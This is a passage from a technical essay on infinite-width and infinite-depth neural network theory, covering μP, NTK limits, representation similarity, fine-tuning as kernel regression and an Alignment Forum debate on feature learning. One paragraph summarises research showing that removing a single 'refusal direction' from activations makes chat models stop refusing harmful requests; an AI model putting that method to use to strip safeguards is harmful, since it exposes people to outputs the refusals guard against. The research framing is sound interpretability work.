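μP does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, a network with one hidden layer has to decide whether a point lies inside or outside a ball in 64 dimensions. The best learning rate kept drifting as the network widened, too slowly for transfer to pay. In another, the best rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

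The results were much better for language models. For a four-layer transformer trained with Adam on Wikitext-103, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at every width up to 2,048, but quadrupling the width still halved the part of the loss that extra width can remove.

To explain how the best learning rate can settle before the loss does as width grows, Ghosh and colleagues split the progress in each training step among directions in every weight matrix. The 60 directions that lowered the loss most accounted for the majority of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at all widths. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, but the amount hardly depended on the learning rate. The top 60 directions thus determine the best learning rate, and the others determine how much a wider network gains. With the optimizer Muon, which spreads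 its updates over many directions, the best learning rate transferred less accurately between widths.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) connects this picture to stability. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ exceeds 2, the distance grows at every step, so the largest curvature limits the learning rate. If the largest curvature is 100 at every width, the limit is 0.02 at every width.

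The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. A random matrix has a continuous band of them, and training pushes a few out of the band. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 under μP, these outliers moved almost identically at widths 256 and 2,048. In deep linear networks under the NTK scaling, their movement depended strongly on width. Training on ImageNet or training language models reshapes the entire band, so this account fits those cases less well. Lauditi and colleagues offer a simplified model of such cases, in which the position of the band's edge still becomes nearly independent of width once the network is wide enough.

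*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that learning-rate transfer works mainly early in training and needs adjusted weight decay to last longer. Good transfer is also not unique to μP. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large comparison that produced a different parametrization, which was no worse in practice. Successful transfer is thus good evidence that the quantities that set the learning rate have settled, but only indirect evidence about the rest of the network.

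### The Discretization Hypothesis

Engineers solve equations for heat or airflow on a computer by replacing continuous space with a grid of points. A finer grid takes more computation but gives a smaller error. Simon and colleagues propose that width and depth play the role of the grid in neural networks. Under their Discretization Hypothesis, most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Being finite saves data, memory and computation but typically makes performance worse.

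The hypothesis would be false if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. The advantage that narrow networks often have over wide ones under the NTK scaling doesn't meet this condition. Narrow networks do better there because they still learn features, and wide networks can get the same benefit from a different scaling, μP. When Atanasov and colleagues widened a convolutional network from 64 channels on CIFAR-10, the test loss got worse under the NTK scaling and better under μP.

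The noisy-label experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because averages of narrow networks beat averages of wide ones even under μP. This advantage would count against the hypothesis only if it survived other remedies for overfitting, such as early stopping, and appeared in more than one setting. Because a defender can always suggest another remedy, the hypothesis is hard to refute. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated it precisely.

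It also matters which infinitely large network a finite one is supposed to approximate. The answer depends on what grows along with the width.

### When data grows with the network

When two quantities grow together, the limit can depend on their ratio. Suppose we draw m random examples with d independent coordinates of variance 1, and use them to estimate the variance of the data in every direction. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but when m and d are large, the estimates fill the range from (1 − √(d/m))² to (1 + √(d/m))².

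| d/m | Smallest estimate | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

All estimates approach 1 if the number of examples grows while d stays fixed, but the errors persist if both grow together.

Similarly, when a network's width grows and the data stays fixed, the network eventually has enough neurons to fit every example, and differences between model sizes disappear. Lauditi and colleagues write that this limit describes wide convolutional networks on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but is too optimistic when the dataset is large relative to the model. Large language models are in the second situation because the usual recipe for spending a computing budget increases the training data in proportion to the number of weights.

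Lauditi and colleagues study deep linear networks in a limit where width, input dimension and number of examples grow in fixed ratios. In this limit the loss still depends on the ratio of width to data, as it does in practice, while μP keeps the leading outliers and the best learning rate nearly constant. Nobody has a comparable theory for deep nonlinear networks. Vyas and colleagues limit their conclusion to a fixed training time, so it doesn't cover limits in which training lengthens as the network widens.

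### When depth grows too

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole network. If L blocks each added something of order 1, the vector would grow without bound as L increased, so each block's contribution needs a divisor. The choice resembles the one between √n and n for neurons. With 100 blocks:

| Divisor | Size of one contribution | Sum of unrelated contributions | Sum of aligned contributions |
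|---|---|---|---|
| √L | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| L | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Dividing by √L keeps the random contributions at the start of training at order 1. The vector then changes randomly from block to block, and in the limit it follows a stochastic differential equation. Training can change each block only slightly, because larger aligned changes would add up to too much. Dividing by L makes the random contributions vanish and lets training change each block by order 1. The vector then changes smoothly with depth and follows an ordinary differential equation. Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained under the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

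In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) study the √L scaling for blocks with a single weight matrix. During training, a matrix W interacts with its transpose, and this interaction remains at infinite width but disappears at infinite depth. In these deep networks, it contributes about 1/L² per block, while the main effect of training contributes about 1/L. Over 100 blocks, the interaction adds up to about 0.01 and the main effect to about 1. Yao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by starting the backward pass from a fresh random copy of the weights. At moderate depth, training went almost exactly as usual. Their measured errors shrank like 1/L + 1/n, which suggests that the depth L and width n can go to infinity in either order.

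Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, take up the other scaling, with two-layer blocks like those in transformers. Let D be the length of the running vector and M the number of neurons in each block. For inputs and outputs of fixed dimension and a fixed number of gradient steps, the network's outputs differ from their limit by at most about

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D,

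up to constants and logarithms. With L = 100 and D = M = 10,000, the three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01. The middle term shows which ratio counts. The blocks together contain LM neurons, and this number has to be much larger than D. A block can even have a single neuron if there are enough blocks. An earlier version of the theorem also required D to be no larger than about M, until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found an argument that removes this condition.

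The limit is also easier to work with than the one for a deep network of fixed depth, whose equations depend on every past update. This limit is plain gradient descent on a differential equation whose weights start Gaussian. Chaintron and colleagues used it to derive a bound, independent of the network's size, on how abruptly the loss changes.

Transformers have more dimensions that can grow. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) takes the number of layers and the number of attention heads to infinity, and allows any number of tokens. It proves that training is well defined in this limit, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss if the loss is already small at the start and the NTK of attention distinguishes between the training inputs. The model consists only of attention layers, with a fixed key matrix and a bias added to the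 query. The theorem gives conditions under which such a network can fit its data, but does not identify the features it learns.

### Different designs, different limits

Each architecture covered by the μP theorems has its own limit. Learning features does not make these limits equal, and sometimes the architecture makes equality impossible.

Shifting the earlier image on a ring of four pixels, x = (1, 1, −1, −1), by two pixels gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is −x. In a fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, a neuron's input sum for −x is the negative of its sum for x. Any neuron that is active for one image therefore outputs 0 for the other, so their similarity is exactly 0 whatever the weights are, before or after training. A convolutional network that averages over all positions gives both images the same representation, so their similarity is exactly 1, again whatever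 the weights are.

If networks of different designs do learn similar features, the reason must lie in something more specific than the existence of a limit.

Models with different architectures can produce nearly the same outputs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and creates a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up. Simon and colleagues reproduce an example from Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which two convolution-based models and one transformer-based model generated nearly identical images from the same noise.

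The data partly explain this agreement. Under squared error, the best noise remover outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. That function depends on the data and not on the network, so models that come close to it must agree, whatever their hidden layers look like. This can't be the full explanation, because the exact optimum for a finite training set would only reproduce training images, and these models generate new ones. They must also generalize in similar ways. Simon and colleagues point to recent theories that accurately predict the behavior of diffusion models by assuming that the networks favor local patterns and adapt to the geometry of images.

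### How similar are the representations?

Comparing hidden layers is harder, because two networks may have different widths and their neurons don't correspond to each other. Researchers therefore compare how each network represents the relations between inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models this way, using images and their captions. The more capable the language model, the more its representation of the captions resembled the vision models' representation of the images. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality.

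*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from the similarity measures themselves. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarity scores for all pairs of inputs. Another, mutual nearest neighbors, finds the ten closest neighbors of each input in both networks and counts how many they share. The table shows each measure's average score on 1,024 inputs when the two representations are independent random numbers and so have nothing in common.

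| Width of both representations | CKA | Shared neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

More capable models tend to be wider, so CKA rises with capability even if the models' representations are no more similar. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

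Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and repeating the whole calculation many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero. If that score is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and asked how closely the similarity followed the language model's ability:

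| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the trend in neighborhoods survived. Models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were close to each other, but not in how far apart those inputs were, even among neighbors. Gröger and colleagues see this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because matching neighborhoods are a weaker form of the same claim.

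However, the two groups of measures differ in more than one way. CKA uses distances across the entire data set, while the neighbor count uses rankings within small neighborhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that it is therefore unclear which difference is responsible, and proposes tests that vary them separately.

The same caution applies in principle to the comparison across widths, since Vyas and colleagues used CKA to compare some of their kernels. Their conclusion does not depend on CKA, however, because the networks' individual predictions also agreed.

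### Shared data as the cause

The leading proposed explanation is that the networks learn from data with the same structure. Photographs and sound recordings have similar statistics at many scales, and word frequencies follow nearly the same law in many languages. An image and its caption also describe the same scene. Two pictures of dogs are likely to have captions about dogs, so a good vision model and a good language model will both place them near each other. This argument doesn't imply that the models will place a dog and a bridge the same distance apart, which may be one reason neighborhoods match better than overall geometry. Gröger and colleagues regard that contrast as the main open question.

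Deep linear networks with different architectures can learn the same features from the same data. With suitable starting weights, these networks learn the patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs one after another, beginning with the strongest. The patterns are properties of the data, so two-layer and five-layer networks learn the same ones, though at different speeds.

The case that shared data makes representations similar is less direct for real networks. Models also share training objectives and optimizers, and few experiments separate the influence of these from that of the data. Networks trained on different collections of photographs develop similar representations, as Simon and colleagues note, but such collections still share most of their statistics.

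The kernel theorems show that wide networks of the same design have nearly the same feature kernel even when their random weights differ, but they don't explain similarities between networks of different designs. Kernels differ across designs. For example, adding a single skip connection changes a similarity from 0.318 to 0.159. A vision model's kernel comes from pixels and a language model's from words, and no theorem relates the two.

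The kernels also stay fixed during training, whereas the agreement that Huh and colleagues reported grows as models become more capable. If frozen kernels caused this agreement, untrained networks would agree as well as trained ones. For shared data to explain it, features must change in response to the data, which is possible in the μP limits but not in the kernel limits.

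## From learned features to model behavior

The Gaussian process and NTK theorems exactly describe the networks they cover, including their outputs after training. If trained language models were such networks, their behavior would follow from a kernel and the training data. The claim that the theorems reveal little about language models therefore needs the further premise that these models' behavior depends on features a frozen hidden layer cannot acquire. The word "feature" has two meanings here, and the argument works only if we can connect them.

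### Two meanings of "feature"

In the theorems, features are simply the last hidden layer's activations, whatever those represent.

In interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, a feature is usually a direction in activation space that stands for a concept, such as "this text mentions a bridge". The dot product of the activations with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has neurons, because they need not be exactly perpendicular. Simon and colleagues list finding a formal definition of such features as an open problem.

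Any such definition must require the direction to separate inputs correctly even when they weren't used to find it. In a wide random layer, a linear readout can fit any labels on a fixed set of inputs. If 500 photographs are each labeled "car" or "no car", some direction will separate the two groups even if the labels are arbitrary.

The feature kernel connects the two meanings. Take one group of inputs with a concept and another without it, and average the activations within each group. The squared distance between the two averages, divided by the width n, is

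(average score within the first group) + (average score within the second) − 2 × (average score between the groups),

where the scores come from the feature kernel. If the kernel stays fixed, training cannot move the groups apart. Nor can it make the concept easier for a new linear readout to detect, which is why pretraining is no help in the kernel limits.

### Movement without a new concept

Activations must move for training to form a new concept, but they can also move without forming one. If training doubled every activation, all the scores in the feature kernel would quadruple, which counts as feature learning in the theorems. In the earlier example with inputs A, B and C, the scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 would become 0.8, 3.2 and 1.6, and each input's score with itself would rise from 1 to 4. Kernel regression would still predict 0.5 for C. Halving the readout weights would give the same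 outputs as before, so the network would have gained no concept.

Training can also change a real network a lot in ways that don't help it on new inputs. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on correct labels and on the same labels shuffled among the examples. A network can memorize shuffled labels, but they contain no pattern that carries over to new inputs. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the NTK did not show which labels the network had trained on. Neither did the number of feature-kernel eigenvectors needed to account for 95% of the trained network's output.

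They also used an artificial task in which fully connected networks can do far better than kernels. With 20,000 examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 for correct labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. Once there were about 3,000 examples, the NTK changed more with correct labels than with shuffled ones. But when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, that difference disappeared, while the test error hardly changed.

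They therefore distinguish the strength of feature learning (how far the representation moves) from its quality, which they measure by how much the network's test error improves on that of its initial NTK. A network can also generalize well with little movement if its initial kernel already suits the task, which matters for fine-tuning because it starts from a trained network.

### Changing a feature inside a language model

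In two well-known experiments, researchers changed a direction inside a language model and observed what the model did. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. This auxiliary network rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

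One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answers that it has none, but with this change it answered that it was the bridge.

The dictionary was incomplete. It reconstructed at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and although the model could name every London borough, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The experiment also used an extreme setting, ten times the normal maximum, so it shows what the direction can do but not how much it contributes to ordinary answers.

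Arditi and colleagues used a simpler method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In tests on 100 requests of each type, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed from their activations, and refused harmless ones when it was added. The researchers did not claim to know what the direction represents, and it could represent harmfulness rather than refusal.

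Both experiments show that an internal direction affects behavior, but this alone does not prove that training formed the direction. Even in a network whose features did not change during training, the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations. Adding the difference between two groups' average activations to that layer therefore shifts the output by exactly the difference between the groups' average outputs.

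The inputs that activate a direction are better evidence. In an untrained language model, every token has a random vector, so the English and Japanese names of the bridge are no more alike than two unrelated phrases. Training in a kernel limit leaves these similarities unchanged, just as it left the Word2Vec vectors random. A direction that responds to both names, and to new sentences containing them, is very hard to explain unless training changed the representation.

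### Fine-tuning is often nearly linear

The best case for the lazy picture comes from fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns a new task from a modest number of examples. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) computed the NTK of a language model at its pretrained weights instead of random ones, then compared kernel regression with actual fine-tuning on 14 classification tasks.

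The model was RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained to fill in missing words. Most of the experiments used a prompt to turn each task into filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model compares "great" and "terrible" as ways to complete a sentence placed after the review. The table shows accuracy on five tasks with 64 training examples per class, averaged over five random choices of examples.

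| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

By Malladi and colleagues' count, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning did. Equal accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning itself was linear, so they also tested this directly. Eight tasks passed both of the following tests:

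- The first-order approximation at the pretrained weights achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's entries changed by less than 2 on average, relative to their original values.

These thresholds are generous, since the second would allow the entries to double. On AG News the kernel did well, but the best learning rates for fine-tuning with Adam took the model outside the linear regime.

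Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Malladi and colleagues suspect that poor prompts also explain the failures, such as the prompt for classifying question types, which was just a colon.

They also give a theoretical reason, using tensor programs. If, with a suitable prompt, the pretrained model's initial error on the new task goes to zero as the model gets wider, then under further stability conditions fine-tuning behaves like training with a fixed kernel. Intuitively, a model that already nearly solves the task needs to change its weights only slightly, as in the earlier example with a large output factor. The experiments used only small training sets and a single model.

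Linear behavior is also a matter of degree. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the weights toward their pretrained values. The table shows their results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2.

| Strength of penalty | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between the outputs and the linear approximation | Accuracy |
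|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty reduced the weights' movement by a factor of about seven without hurting accuracy, but it brought the outputs only slightly closer to the linear approximation. A strong penalty brought them closer but lowered accuracy by two points.

Small weight changes are thus weak evidence of frozen features. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) justify a kernel analysis of the language model LLaMA-3-8B on the grounds that the model's weights drifted by less than 0.011 on average during fine-tuning. But the powers of n allow activations to change by order 1 while a hidden matrix of width 4,096 changes by only about 1/64 of its size, or 0.016. Kowsher and Chen treat the kernel as a guide to design rather than an exact description, and it worked well as a guide.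 The kernel analysis suggested that later positions in a text carry the most useful training signal. Sending gradients through only the last few hundred positions matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all their tasks and used less memory.

### A changing kernel with a stable shape

This kind of analysis may work for larger language models even if the kernel isn't constant. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its directions change very little. Fine-tuning mainly amplifies directions that the pretrained model already has. If the kernel at each moment is a multiple of the starting kernel, training follows the same path as it would with a constant kernel, but at a different speed.

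Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one answer changes the probability of others. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they checked the assumption that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, which is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) expresses this influence as the product of three factors: the similarity of the two examples, as measured by the tangent kernel; the gap between the prediction and the label; and a normalization from softmax.

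Ren and Sutherland use this analysis to explain why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts from the answer to another. They propose that training on one answer also raises the probability of related ones. They also describe a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If this training runs too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely.

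Lowering one answer's probability can also lower another's. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a gradient step on their scores, with learning rate 1, lowers the third answer's probability. The new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second answer also becomes less likely because the step raises the first two answers' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the first answer's score rises more.

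*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning, again with a kernel that may change during training.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, so tangent kernels are useful for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output.

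One measure is a training example's Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when that example is added, taken over every possible order of adding the examples. Computing it exactly for a language model would require fine-tuning the model on an enormous number of subsets. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) approximates fine-tuning with kernel regression, using the NTK at the pretrained weights.

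With A labeled 1 and B labeled −1, the earlier three-input example gives these predictions for C:

| Training examples | Prediction for C |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | −0.4 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

Adding A raises the prediction by 0.8 if it comes first and by 0.9 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.85. The value for B is −0.35, and the two add up to the prediction of 0.5. Simon and colleagues list data attribution with tangent kernels as one way theory already helps with large models.

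### Why this does not rescue the infinite-width theorem

All of these methods use a kernel computed after pretraining, whereas the infinite-width theorem concerns the kernel of a random network. The formula is the same, but the weights differ. In the NTK limit, pretraining leaves the kernel unchanged, so a random network with the same prompt should be as good a starting point as RoBERTa. But a random network would not systematically give "great" a higher probability than "terrible" after a favorable review.

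In the two-pixel example from the Omniglot discussion, earlier training stretched the informative pixel, and a fixed kernel then gave the right answer. Near-linear fine-tuning is evidence about this second stage, but it does not show how the first stage produced the kernel.

Malladi and colleagues' theorem also takes learned features as given, so it cannot explain how they formed. It allows the starting weights to come from pretraining and assumes that a sufficiently wide pretrained model can solve the new task.

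### The Alignment Forum debate

In 2021, users of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, debated what the kernel results meant for real networks. The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argued that training in these limits does not change what individual neurons compute, so a useful neuron, such as a car detector, would already have to exist in the randomly initialized network. It concluded that the models cannot explain feature learning or meaningful transfer to new tasks.

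A commenter, johnswentworth, accepted the proof about individual neurons but questioned this interpretation. Interpretability researchers often study combinations of neurons, and many tiny changes might add up to a large change in a combination. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, might then reveal learned features. The post's author replied that almost every combination stays fixed, but that some, aligned with the output's gradient, do change.

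Most of this objection fails because the feature kernel, the table of similarity scores between inputs, does not change in the limit. The leading principal components and each input's position along them depend only on that table. The combination that the network's own readout computes does change noticeably, as in the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, but that combination is the network's output.

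Johnswentworth also pointed out that transfer could still happen through the function the network starts from, if it keeps its old readout. When many functions fit the new examples, the starting point affects which one training finds. The post's author agreed and revised the claim to say that the NTK does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible".

Suppose a network learned from the old task to output 1 for both A and C, which have similarity 0.8, and the new task provides a label only for A. The formula for the end of training then gives a prediction for C of 0.8 × (new label of A) + 0.2.

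| New labels of A and C | Prediction for C, from scratch | Prediction for C, after the old task |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Both −1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The old task helps if the labels keep their signs and hurts if they flip, whereas a learned feature that made A and C more similar would help in both cases.

The commenter had found one study in which transfer with tangent kernels seemed to work. The post's author noticed that the researchers had first trained the network with ordinary gradient descent and then computed the kernel, as Malladi and colleagues later did. Another commenter asked whether a large enough random network might contain car detectors by chance. The author replied that they would be so rare that they would barely affect the kernel.

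Chris Mingard defended a different view in a related discussion. Mingard and colleagues had found evidence that gradient descent tends to reach the same functions as random sampling, which draws random weights repeatedly and keeps the networks that fit the data. If most such networks compute simple functions, this could explain why trained networks generalize. Mingard conjectured that feature learning mainly reduces the number of neurons needed. In this view, a narrow network has to adapt its early layers to express the target function at all, while a very wide one can use random layers.

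The weight-posterior theorem of Hron and colleagues, which came up in that discussion, makes the conjecture hard to defend for very wide networks. Since the layers below the readout keep their random distribution, sampling has the same weakness as any fixed kernel on some easily described targets, such as the three-bit parity. The post's author made the related point that the proofs behind Mingard's view show that the functions random networks compute frequently are simple, but not that random networks compute every simple function frequently.

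At moderate width, random sampling can favor hidden layers that suit the data, as the earlier calculation for 100 neurons showed. But sampling then changes the distribution of features, so it no longer explains generalization without learned features. Göring and colleagues, including Mingard, later wrote that the networks' advantage over kernels "stems from the ability of neural networks to learn features".

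### Which questions have answers for many architectures

A general method can answer some questions about neural networks for nearly every standard architecture, but the answers to others depend on what a particular network has learned.

| Question | What determines the answer | Solvable for many architectures at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Do signals fade or blow up in an untrained network? | Architecture and initial weights | Yes |
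| What does a wide network predict after lazy training? | Its fixed kernel and the training data | Yes |
| Do the hidden layers keep changing as the network widens? | Scaling and optimizer | Largely |
| Which concepts does a network form? | The entire training process, including the data | No |
| How does it respond to unfamiliar inputs? | The similarities it has learned | No |

A "yes" means that one method applies to all these designs, although each design has its own kernel and therefore its own numerical answer. For the last two questions, the μP limits determine an answer for any given data and training schedule. But for deep nonlinear networks, the only general way to find that answer is to calculate the whole training run and then interpret the result.

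The two-pixel example shows why a model's architecture alone doesn't determine how it treats an unfamiliar input. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 made the network classify the new drawing as character A. If earlier training had stretched the second coordinate instead, the drawing's dot products with the examples of A and B would be −35 and 35, and a network with the same architecture and the same two examples would classify the drawing as B.
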